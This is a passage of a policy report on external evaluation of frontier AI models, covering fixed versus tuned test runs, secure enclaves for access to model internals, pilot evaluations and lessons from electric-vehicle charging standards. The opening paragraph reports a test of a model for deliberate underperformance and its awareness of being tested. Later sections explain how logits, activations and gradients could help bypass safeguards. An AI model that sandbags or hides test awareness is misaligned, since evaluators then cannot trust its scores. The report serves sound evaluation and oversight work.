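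OpenAI lists other distortions that a report should address. A model may refuse a task it could have done, may have seen the answer in training, or may do badly on purpose, and a task may be impossible because a file is missing. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by making it believe that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control cases.

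### Two runs in one report

OpenAI's distinction between comparison and strongest performance suggests a rule that would serve both purposes:

1. Run every model on the same tasks, with the same harness and scoring, at the same series of budgets. Publish the scores as a curve.
2. Run each model again on those tasks with the strongest setup that the evaluator can build in the time available, and include the developer's own harness among those tried. Do the tuning on separate tasks.
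3. Publish both results, with the harness, the budgets, the number of attempts and the score before and after removing invalid successes. State whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

Suppose model A scores 40% in the fixed setup and 65% in a tuned one, while model B scores 45% and 50%. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 60%, only the tuned run shows that A needs them. Readers who saw only the fixed scores would rank B as the more capable model and miss the danger. If they saw only the tuned scores, they could not tell whether A is better or whether the evaluator found a better harness for it.

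Under this rule, evaluators could use Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's in the tuned run, but the fixed run would use a harness that no developer had optimised for its own models. ReAct is a plausible candidate because it is simple. Even a neutral harness suits some models better than others, as METR found when preliminary tests favoured ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Using a small set of shared harnesses, which OpenAI also permits for comparisons, would reduce that bias but cost more.

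The report should also include the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, this is *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $100 an attempt therefore has an expected cost of $2,000 per success. That is little to a criminal who expects to steal $1 million, even though a 5% score may look harmless. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts.

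The main obstacle is time. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, which involves running every task six times and restarting often when something breaks. An evaluator with less than a week of access could not do that twice. It could do a smaller fixed run and state that it had not tried to find the model's strongest performance, so that readers don't mistake a low score for the limit of the model's ability. A common interface would save more time on the fixed run, where evaluators can reuse the same code for every model, than on tuning, which depends more on skill and on knowing how the model behaves.

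Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed test. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting approaches may encourage gaming, and suggests that evaluators keep a large part of their test questions private. Evaluators could likewise keep a large part of the tasks in the fixed run private while publishing the harness, the budgets and the scoring method.

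### What the official guidance asks for

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) similarly advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. But it advises them to decide how far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers based on what they want to learn. When a prompt works badly with one model, the result shows little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

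The guidance is stricter about tuning than OpenAI's playbook. It recommends splitting the questions into three groups: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the final run. Otherwise evaluators may fit the setup to these particular questions and report a score that is too high. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and they would not work for small sets of difficult tasks. Of the 12 FrontierMath problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, only two to four would be left for the final run. METR instead tunes on a small set and tests on a larger one, which makes more sense when long tasks are scarce and expensive to write.

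NAAIMES lets the evaluator choose between a fixed and a tuned setup, so a report could follow its advice and give results from only one. The guidance does not directly cover tests of agents, where harness and budget have the largest effects and evaluators most need a common rule.

The network built on an American draft with a wider scope, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 as voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents, and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, resemblance to real use, control of costs, and optimising performance. The draft also encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the totals, and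 to qualify their claims.

A common test setup makes scores comparable, but getting the best performance from a model can require a setup tailored to it. Reporting one run with each setup would serve both aims. It would also make the draft's advice on qualified claims easier to follow, because each score would come with the conditions that produced it.

The Princeton University researchers want NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Two models can both succeed 70% of the time, one always failing the same 30% of tasks and the other failing different tasks on each run. Their average scores would be identical in any harness, but a company could work around only the first model's failures, because they are predictable. Evaluators should therefore repeat each task several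 times in both the fixed and the tuned run, and report how much the results vary.

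## Whether deep access can be given without leaking secrets

The fixed and tuned runs need only a model's outputs. Tests for behaviour that a model conceals may also need its internals, which developers worry would help rivals copy the model or criminals get round its safeguards. Security can delay access even after a developer offers it. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two still had to agree on how to keep that access secure on the European side.

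One proposal is to run the evaluator's test and the model together on a sealed computer that releases only agreed results. How well this protects secrets depends on what those results could reveal.

### What each signal could reveal

Log-probabilities, a form of the token probabilities used in grey-box access, cover even tokens the model nearly chose, so someone training an imitation of the model learns more from each query than they would from the text alone. Hurel and colleagues, in a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, also cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model.

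Activations reveal more of the design. The activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width, which developers often keep secret. Activations may also show how the model represents a harmful request, which could help an attacker bypass its safeguards.

The risk from gradients depends on whether the evaluator computes them with respect to the model's inputs or its weights. An input gradient shows which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a particular answer, so it could also help an attacker. A weight gradient contains one number for every weight in the model, so it reveals the model's size and structure, and a large collection of weight gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

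Fine-tuning reveals less about the design, but it produces an altered model. An evaluator may want to test whether further training can bring back a dangerous ability, but that training can also remove safeguards, and the worst outcome is that the altered copy escapes.

| Signal | What it could give away | RUSI rating for model theft | RUSI rating for bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Behaviour that an imitation can learn from | Medium | High |
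| Activations | Width, number of layers, internal representations | High | Medium |
| Gradients | Weak points in safeguards; size and structure | Not rated separately | Not rated separately |
| Fine-tuning | An altered copy without safeguards | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from reading activations as high, but they put it in the same category as reading weights, and the theft they describe is mainly direct copying of the weights. An interface that returned activations but never weights should carry less risk. The ratings are also expert judgements from three workshops in late 2025 that Google supported. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

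The closest real example cited of a leak through outside access is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta gave the model's weights to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in its training data, and later scores will be too high. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on deeper access has protected developers and overlooked evaluators, which makes it harder to trust an evaluator's independence.

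### How a sealed computer works

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it by processing it in an enclave, whose memory is hidden even from the machine's own operating system. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave and can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of which code is running.

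The proof starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave's software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer, which is a short value that changes if the software changes. It then signs the hashes. A separate key encrypts the enclave's memory, and the chip destroys that key when the enclave stops.

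A fingerprint is of little use unless people know which software it identifies. *Double Blind Evals* therefore calls for public code that always builds into an identical program, so that each party can build its own copy and compare fingerprints. The software also has to block remote logins and unapproved outgoing messages, because an enclave protects the program it runs even if that program leaks secrets.

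A developer and an evaluator may each want to keep some of their code hidden from the other. The proposal would allow this if the enclave can confirm that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, would build on this hardware. Its design has three components:

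- Confidential computing protects the model and the test while they run.
- A standardised Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the evaluator analytical signals but not the model's raw parameters.
- A controlled release process, which the paper calls a "governed egress pipeline", limits how much information can leave.

The paper describes the first component as production-ready. The interface has a concrete design but still needs building and testing, and the paper proposes a small pilot facility.

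Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has described a similar architecture in a white paper. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the signals this architecture would allow. Evaluators could capture activations, alter them during a run, and obtain input gradients. In models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, they could also see which sub-networks handled it. The list leaves out weight gradients, which is sensible because they expose more of the model.

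The ICML paper offers three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so a developer that refuses one might accept another. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. But in the pilot that *Double Blind Evals* describes, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the attestation, so the company under test was also the one the evaluators had to trust not to collude. Using an independent cloud company would remove that overlap, but the developer would have to let its weights leave its own machines.

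Hurel and colleagues treat enclaves as only one safeguard among many. They also recommend security screening for evaluators' staff, reviews of session logs, accounts that expire automatically and contracts that require data to be deleted. Hardware alone isn't enough, because an enclave gives somebody using a stolen login the same access as a legitimate evaluator. In their analysis, stolen credentials and access that continues after its authorised period make every other risk worse.

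Their report also uses the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, but moves raw chains of thought and system prompts from the lowest level to the middle one.

### One test from request to result

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model recognises a test without saying so in its chain of thought. The evaluator has 500 private prompts and a set of labelled examples for training a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's activations whether it has recognised a test. The steps below follow the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* and add the proposed interface and release check.

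| Step | What happens | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The evaluator asks to run a probe on one layer's activations and receive a yes or no for each prompt. The developer agrees. | The evaluator trusts the developer to supply the right model. |
| 2. Check | One party starts the enclave. Both compare its signed fingerprints with the ones they expect. | Both trust the chip makers, and trust the cloud company not to collude with them. |
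| 3. Rehearsal | The developer supplies a dummy model, and the evaluator uses it to test its code. | The evaluator trusts that the dummy connects in the same way as the real model. |
| 4. Upload | The developer uploads the weights and its code. The evaluator uploads the prompts, examples and its own code. | Both trust the enclave's software not to contain a flaw that leaks data. |
| 5. Approval | Each party reviews the other's code, with secret parts hidden, and approves the run. | Each trusts the approved list of functions to contain the hidden code. |
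| 6. Run | The software trains the probe, runs the prompts and applies the probe to the activations. | The evaluator trusts the interface to pass on the true activations. |
| 7. Release | The release check confirms that the output is 500 yes-or-no answers and sends it to the evaluator. | The developer trusts the check to block anything else. |

The check in step 2 has to come before the upload. Similarly, a charging standard requires a DC station to test the insulation before the car connects its battery. But an insulation test measures the fault directly, while the reliability of an attestation depends on how well the manufacturer protects its keys.

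The release check matters because raw activations contain far more data than a test's answers. For 500 prompts, if each prompt and its reply total 1,000 tokens and the model's width is 10,000, one layer produces 500 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 5 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. The 500 answers fit into 63 bytes at one bit each. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so copying it through 63-byte outputs would take about 12 billion tests. A few bytes could still reveal a small secret, such as the number of layers, so the release check should fix the output format in advance and limit the total output across all of an evaluator's tests.

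Before the run, both parties approve the code and choose who will receive the output. The developer therefore can't look at an embarrassing result and then stop the enclave from releasing it, although the contract might still let the developer block publication.

The enclave leaves a gap in step 1 because it can prove which weights the evaluator tested, but not that customers use the same ones. To close the gap, the developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the released model and let somebody check that the model served to customers matches it.

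An evaluator with a precise question can work from a fixed output without seeing the raw activations, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for may need to browse them. A strict release check would prevent that.

### What the pilots tested

In 2024 AISI and Anthropic tested the procedure with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft. They ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were public, because the aim was to see whether two organisations could approve each other's computations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1.

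In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first pilot with real secrets on both sides, a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite running on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the enclave also hid the model's answers from Google.

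*Double Blind Evals* reports no safety scores for the model. Its result is that the procedure worked, with one significant exception. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the team could not replace with open-source components, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. The protection of AVERI's prompts therefore rested partly on trust in Google, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

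Neither evaluator examined Gemini's internals. Pour Demain has tested that kind of access on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters. The test used eight NVIDIA H200 chips and vLLM-Lens, AISI's tool for reading activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and sells enclave services.

| Pilot | Secret model | Secret test | Access to internals |
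|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2024 | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.1, June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these pilots gave an outside evaluator access to the internals of a secret model, which is the purpose of the ICML design.

Encryption slows ordinary use only slightly. It added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports software changes that remove most of the slowdown on newer chips. When vLLM-Lens was reading activations, encryption added 33.4% to running time.

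The difference comes from how the software runs the model. The software normally records the instructions for producing one token and replays them on the graphics chip. vLLM-Lens can't read activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send the instructions one at a time, and encryption slows each exchange between the two chips.

These percentages leave out the time lost by giving up the replay. In separate timings by McCann-Sayles and Verma, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens and encryption. Reading activations in an enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, and most of the added time came from vLLM-Lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using replay for every layer the evaluator isn't inspecting, which could recover much of the lost time.

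*Double Blind Evals* identifies the human work of legal agreements and code review as the slowest part, rather than computing time. A standard interface could help because lawyers and security staff could approve the same software once and reuse most of their work.

### One target for attackers

If every developer used the same interface, an attacker who found a flaw in it could try it against all of them. The hardware is already a shared target. *Crossroads* (2026), a paper on blockchain software, cites recent attacks that leaked data from commercial enclaves and others that forged attestations. Forged attestations are especially dangerous because they could lead a developer to upload its weights to an unprotected machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security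 certifications. "Production-ready" is therefore a fair description of the hardware's speed and availability, but it overstates the hardware's resistance to a foreign intelligence service.

Developers who built separate interfaces would still face the hardware risk, since they would probably buy chips from the same few manufacturers. They would also lose the benefit of shared software fixes. A developer can refuse to upload anything to an enclave whose firmware is older than a version the developer considers safe.

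The objection is much stronger against a shared facility than against a shared specification. Developers can follow the same specification in separate enclaves, with different keys, and shut each one down after the test. A permanent centre that held several companies' models would be a far more attractive target. Even with separate enclaves, developers should keep their ordinary defences. ANSSI considers confidential computing a valuable extra layer of protection, and *Crossroads* uses enclaves only as an optional addition to its main security.

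### Models that differ inside

A common interface also needs signals that mean roughly the same thing in different models. *vLLM-Lens* provides some evidence that this is possible. It reports running one evaluation on five open models from different developers, with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, in less than six minutes each.

All five have a residual stream, a running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which is the only part of a model that vLLM-Lens currently works with. An interface could request the residual stream halfway through the layers of any such model. But the numbers don't mean the same thing from one model to the next. The thousandth number might help represent deception in one model and French grammar in another, and the models may differ in width.

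The best reply is to standardise the question asked about each model rather than the internal signal used to answer it. The evaluator would send every developer the same labelled examples, and the software would train a separate probe for each model inside the enclave. The software would return the probe's findings and its accuracy on examples not used in training. Comparisons would still need care, because a low rate of test recognition could mean either that the model rarely recognises tests or that the probe is bad at detecting when it does. More specialised signals, such as the choice of sub-network, would have to be optional because some models don't have them.

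Hardware differences may be harder to get around. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1, Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. A developer might have to move its model to different chips for the evaluation, and the evaluator would then need evidence that the moved model behaved like the original.

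### Evaluators on the developer's premises

Developers can also let evaluators work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. This would be a large change, because most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

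An evaluator on site can browse activations, follow up on surprising results and examine models that the developer uses only internally. The evaluator also sees more of the developer's secrets, so the developer has to rely on screening, supervision and contracts to protect them. An enclave is better for tests that the evaluator wants to hide from the developer, such as a government's questions about weapons. Evaluators could explore on site and then run their secret tests in an enclave.

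Europe may be the first to try giving evaluators access to a secret model's internals. In July 2026 the European Commission presented a plan to develop secure testing environments and its own capacity to evaluate advanced models, according to MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations*. OpenMined and Pour Demain proposed a European pilot at a Brussels event in November, where the panel included staff from the EU's AI Office, as described in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* recommends starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory once they have proved feasible. To show that they are feasible, a pilot would have to run at least one test of a closed model's internals and report how much delay it caused, which code outsiders could not inspect and which requests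 the developer refused.

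## When to fix a standard while the technology is changing

Even a secure, well-designed interface can be made a standard too early or too late. Choosing too early can commit everyone to a design that no longer suits the technology, while waiting leaves more incompatible equipment to replace. California's 2001 charging rule illustrates both risks, because the state estimated what a delay would cost and later had to replace the plug it had chosen.

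### What California expected a delay to cost

The California Air Resources Board's staff compared setting a standard that took effect in 2006 with letting the market settle on one by 2009. The state had about 2,000 electric cars in 2001, and staff expected carmakers to sell 43,000 more during the three years of delay, including 25,000 from the four companies that did not use the chosen system. Replacing public chargers would cost $1.4–2 million if the board acted at once and $4.2–6.3 million if it waited.

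The difference, $2.8–4.3 million, is $112 to $172 for each of the 25,000 cars, or at most about 5% of the $3,200 that an inductive charging system cost. But the estimate covered only public chargers, leaving out home chargers and the loss to drivers whose cars no longer matched most new stations. Staff also argued that rival plugs made buyers think electric cars were not ready. That effect may have mattered more than the retrofit cost, but it was much harder to price.

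All of this depended on a forecast that California would have 100,000 electric cars by 2010, although the board elsewhere expected about 60,000 zero-emission vehicles. Both forecasts were far off. In May 2010 a charging station with the redesigned J1772 connector opened in the Sacramento area, probably the first public one. Automotive Fleet's *Calif. EV Station Uses SAE Charging Standard* (2010) reported that no car on the road could use it yet. According to Barret's *Reconnect California Program* (2020), plug-in cars only began to enter the market late that year.

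Waiting three years would therefore have cost California very little. The staff could not have known this, since the law then required carmakers to build the cars. But they treated the forecast as certain, and a regulator should discount the cost of waiting by the chance that the market fails to grow. If that chance were 50%, the expected extra retrofit cost would have been only $1.4–2.2 million.

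### A rule tied to an old plug

SAE's first edition of J1772, in 1996, included a non-binding appendix that named a rectangular connector made by Avcon as the best of those tested and listed a design from the Japanese firm Yazaki as the fallback. The 2001 edition specified the Avcon connector. In January 2010 SAE replaced it with a round one that Yazaki had developed.

The main reason for the redesign was probably power. In 2001, industry standards limited ordinary AC charging to 32 amps, or about 7.7 kilowatts. The new connector could carry up to 80 amps, or 19.2 kilowatts. Avcon had a higher-power prototype in 2001 but told the board it was waiting for industry support before spending more on it. The board's staff expected that SAE would have to revise J1772 before carmakers could offer faster charging through on-board chargers. The market then collapsed, which made a redesign easier because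 few cars still used the old plug.

California's rule was slower to change. The California Air Resources Board approved it in June 2001, while the new edition of J1772 was still a draft. The board's *Updated Informative Digest* records that the final text cited "J1772 REV NOV 2001". Regulators usually cite a dated edition so that a private committee cannot change the law by revising its document. But this also means the law stays the same when the committee has good reason to change the design.

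The California Air Resources Board (2011) did not propose citing the January 2010 edition of SAE J1772 until December 2011, and it settled the amended text in March 2012. From January 2010 until then, the rule named a connector that the industry had abandoned. Carmakers adopted the new design anyway, and the Nissan Leaf reached American drivers with the new inlet in late 2010. SAE published another edition in October 2012, which allowed charging in as little as 20 minutes, according to Automotive Fleet's *SAE International Releases New Fast-Charging Standard for PHEVs and EVs* (2012). California's citation was therefore out of date again within months, but this mattered less the second time because the amended rule cited only the parts of J1772 on AC charging, and the new edition mainly added DC charging.

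The stations needed replacing too. California's energy commission and ClipperCreek, which makes charging equipment, spent $3.5 million on 799 charging ports at 313 sites, or about $4,400 a port. Staff had forecast $1.4–2 million, but the figures are not directly comparable because the programme also added new sites and developed new metering equipment. More than half of the proposed sites declined, though ClipperCreek had assumed that owners of old stations would welcome a free upgrade, and finding other sites took hundreds of hours of unplanned work. ClipperCreek left at least one paddle charger at each site that already had one, so that drivers of older cars could still charge.

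California's broader choices, metal contacts and an on-board charger, outlasted the plug. If a regulator had required only those two things in law and left the connector's dimensions to a document it could update quickly, it would have had much less to amend.

### How SAE settled Tesla's connector in stages

SAE moved more gradually with J3400, its version of Tesla's connector. It published documents of increasing authority while carmakers were already preparing to use the design.

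| Document | Date | What companies and regulators could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| J3400 technical information report | December 2023 | Develop products from a shared first specification, knowing that SAE might change it |
| J3400 recommended practice | Vote in September 2024, release by 9 October | Manufacture the connector with more confidence, and cite it in regulations |
| J3400/2 standard | 2025 | Rely on mature dimensions for the connector and inlet |

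The Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *SAE Task Force Votes to Establish J3400 Standard as Recommended Practice* (2024) reported "overwhelming support" for the change. The document came out within a month, and the Joint Office (2024) said then that the document would let any supplier or manufacturer use the connector. But a recommended practice can still change a great deal. The edition of J1772 that California cited in 2001 was also a recommended practice.

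J3400 is now a family of documents. The main one describes the whole system, J3400/1 covers adapters, and J3400/2 covers only the mechanical design of the connector and inlet. SAE can therefore keep the plug's dimensions fixed while it revises other parts of the standard.

J3400/2 also changed the plug. Most existing Superchargers have connectors designed for 500 volts, but some newer cars have batteries that charge at higher voltages. To raise the limit to 1,000 volts, the new design removes small pieces of material between the power pins and the smaller contacts. This lengthens the path current would have to take along the surface to leak between them. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *SAE J3400/2 Update Brings Quicker NACS Charging*, Rodney McGee, who chairs SAE's task force, said Tesla itself had proposed the change about a year before SAE took over the connector.

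Stations that follow J3400 must supply anything from 200 to 920 volts, so one cable can charge both older Teslas and newer high-voltage cars. SAE improved the connector while keeping it compatible with the cars already using it, which it had not managed with J1772 in 2010. It succeeded partly because millions of Teslas were on the road, and a plug that no longer fitted them would have been unacceptable.

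### The same two costs in AI evaluation

AI tests have changed much faster than plugs. In 2023, evaluators mostly gave a model one question at a time and graded the answer. By 2026, some of METR's tasks would take a person a full working day. METR estimates that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every 131 days. At that rate, task length would grow about twelvefold in the 470 days between SAE's announcement that it would standardise Tesla's connector and the release of the recommended practice. It would grow more than sixtyfold in the 26 months that California took to update its citation.

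A committee that fixed a set of tasks or a token budget at the start of such a process would probably publish a standard that no longer suited the best models. NAAIMES (2026) left agents out of its guidance, noting that testing them raises further questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration.

Mistakes should be easier to correct in software, however, because a developer can run an old endpoint and a new one side by side without any construction work. Changing an AI standard can still be difficult, mostly for reasons other than the coding. Lawyers have to revise contracts, security staff have to review the new code, and evaluators can no longer compare new results with old ones if developers have withdrawn the older models.

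The harm from waiting varies even more between the parts of an evaluation. Somebody can still write adapters if developers keep separate request formats for another two years, but if evaluators don't record which model version they tested, nobody may be able to find out later. Gaps like this already affect most of the shared database that Batzner and colleagues built.

### What is stable enough to fix now

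A standard should therefore begin with the parts that change slowly and whose absence does lasting damage.

| Part | What a standard could fix now | What it should leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the tested model | Exact version, provider, system prompt, and which safeguards were on | How to describe products that combine several models |
| Logs | Every input, output and tool call, with times | New kinds of event |
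| Result records | Score on each task, number of attempts, budget and scoring rule | Methods of analysis |
| Access terms | Minimum time, model versions offered, confidentiality and rights to publish | Longer or deeper access for riskier models |
| Harness | A duty to name the harness and its version | Its design |
| Internal signals | A common way to request a signal and describe what comes back | Which signals every model must provide |

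Recent statistical work adds a reason to record the score on each task as well as the average. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, use statistical models to estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from different sources. Researchers can't do this analysis if an evaluator has kept only the average. With full records, they could apply both this analysis and methods not yet invented to the results of old tests.

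Access terms are the most debatable entry in the table. They change slowly partly because developers are reluctant to offer more access, and fixing today's typical terms would build that reluctance into the standard. Definitions are safer to fix than amounts. A contract can keep the same definition of "fine-tuning access" or "business day" even if the required number of days later rises from 20 to 40, as it might if evaluations start to use longer tasks.

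Harnesses affect scores too much to standardize early. Standardizing internal signals early is also risky, because developers may adopt model designs that lack the residual stream or use it differently. A committee that specified those signals now would have no enclave test of a secret model's internals to learn from, and so even less experience than SAE had with the Avcon connector.

Logs and model names will need some changes too. A team of agents may exchange thousands of messages that do not belong to any single conversation, and a product may route one request through several models. A record format can allow for this by letting evaluators add fields and requiring software to keep any field it does not recognise.

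### Formal standards work in 2026

Standards bodies are moving slowly, in roughly this order. In January, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Most of what it has published since is guidance rather than technical specifications.

| Work | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Benchmark tests of language models | Draft in January 2026; comments closed 31 March |
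| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Report published in 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | A method for designing evaluations | Draft on 4 August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | How to measure "uplift" | Draft on 24 November 2026; comments close 22 February 2027 |
| NIST's proposal to ISO/IEC | A general framework for AI testing | Outline in 2025; still an outline on 30 July 2026 |
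| CEN and CENELEC's AI Act standards | High-risk AI systems | Delayed; target of late 2026 for the main ones |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) discusses the newest draft. Uplift is the amount by which access to a model improves what people can do, for example in planning a cyberattack. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current heading for this field.

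NIST AI 200-2 is almost the opposite of a single common test. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes a four-stage method that an organisation uses to assemble its own evaluation from a set of events and tools, and contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The method covers agents as well as language models, but two organisations could follow it and still get results that are hard to compare.

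A separate NIST programme does have a common interface. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported the launch of the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July. It grades models on data NIST keeps private, and developers can enter any model that works with the programme's API and meets its criteria, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST is starting with a few models and tasks and plans to expand in four phases, so it can correct the interface before many people depend on it. But participation is voluntary, and an API for grading performance does not give outsiders access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

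The route to a formal international standard is longer. Under the plan in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), NIST writes a full draft with public comments and submits it to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, experts from member countries negotiate the final text, and NIST has no more influence than any other contributor. ISO commonly allows 18 months to three years for a project. Since NIST had only an outline in July 2026, a finished standard before 2028 is unlikely.

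NIST's planned standard for AI testing would not define an evaluation interface. NIST explained in the outline that the field was "developing too rapidly" for a specific technical standard. That is a good reason to leave test methods open, but it applies less to records. NIST's own progress suggests this. Its pilot project on AI standards covers two topics, testing and documentation. By July 2026 NIST had released a full draft on documentation, listing the fields that public descriptions of models and datasets should or could include, but the testing standard was still an outline.

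In Europe, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures in October 2025 to speed up their delayed standards for high-risk systems, but those standards do not cover how outside evaluators connect to frontier models.

### Versions, minimum requirements and review dates

Standards bodies and regulators can reduce the risk of lock-in by deciding in advance how a standard will change. One method is versioning, in which every edition has a number and each piece of software lists the editions it supports. Under ISO 15118, a car starts a charging session by sending the station a list of the protocol versions it can use, and the station picks one that both support. In MCP, an application and a server also agree on a dated version of the protocol before they exchange anything else.

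An evaluation interface could do the same by requiring developers to support the previous version for a year after a new one appears. But supporting two versions at once could require more connections. In the earlier example, five developers and 12 evaluators needed 17 connections to a common layer, and a second version could raise that to as many as 34. Old versions should therefore have a fixed end date.

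A law could also require developers to use any edition of the standard on a published list, and let a regulator add editions after a short consultation. The regulator would still control what the law requires, and developers could adopt an improved edition without waiting 26 months for a full amendment.

Minimum requirements are another way to limit lock-in, because they let companies exceed the standard or use an alternative. The California Air Resources Board's *Electric Vehicle Charging Requirements* (2012) allowed a carmaker to apply to use a different AC inlet if it supplied a rigid adapter with every car and an approved laboratory had tested both the inlet and the adapter. Tesla launched the Model S that year with its own inlet and a J1772 adapter. The exception left room for Tesla's design, which later displaced J1772 in new American cars. An AI rule could likewise accept a developer's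 own interface if the developer supplied translation software that passed a public set of tests.

The wording of a minimum requirement also affects how long it stays useful. California originally required an on-board charger with an output of at least 3.3 kilovolt-amperes. The 2012 version let carmakers meet the requirement with 3.3 kilowatts or with enough power to charge the car fully in less than four hours. The second option is based on the result for the driver, so it still makes sense when batteries change. Likewise, an AI standard would last longer if it required evaluators to raise the token budget until the score stopped improving, instead of setting a fixed number of tokens.

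Parts of a standard that will become outdated despite careful wording need review dates based on how quickly each part changes. Record fields might need a review every three years. But at METR's estimated rate, the length of task that models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year, so anything tied to task length needs a review at least annually. A standard could also require an early review when the best models complete most of its longest tasks.

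Each part of the standard should also have its own rule for what happens if the reviewers miss the date. A task set should lapse unless the standards body renews it, because an outdated one can mislead readers into thinking that a model has reached its limit. Minimum access terms should stay in force until a replacement is ready. Otherwise, a developer could regain the right to refuse evaluators by delaying the review.
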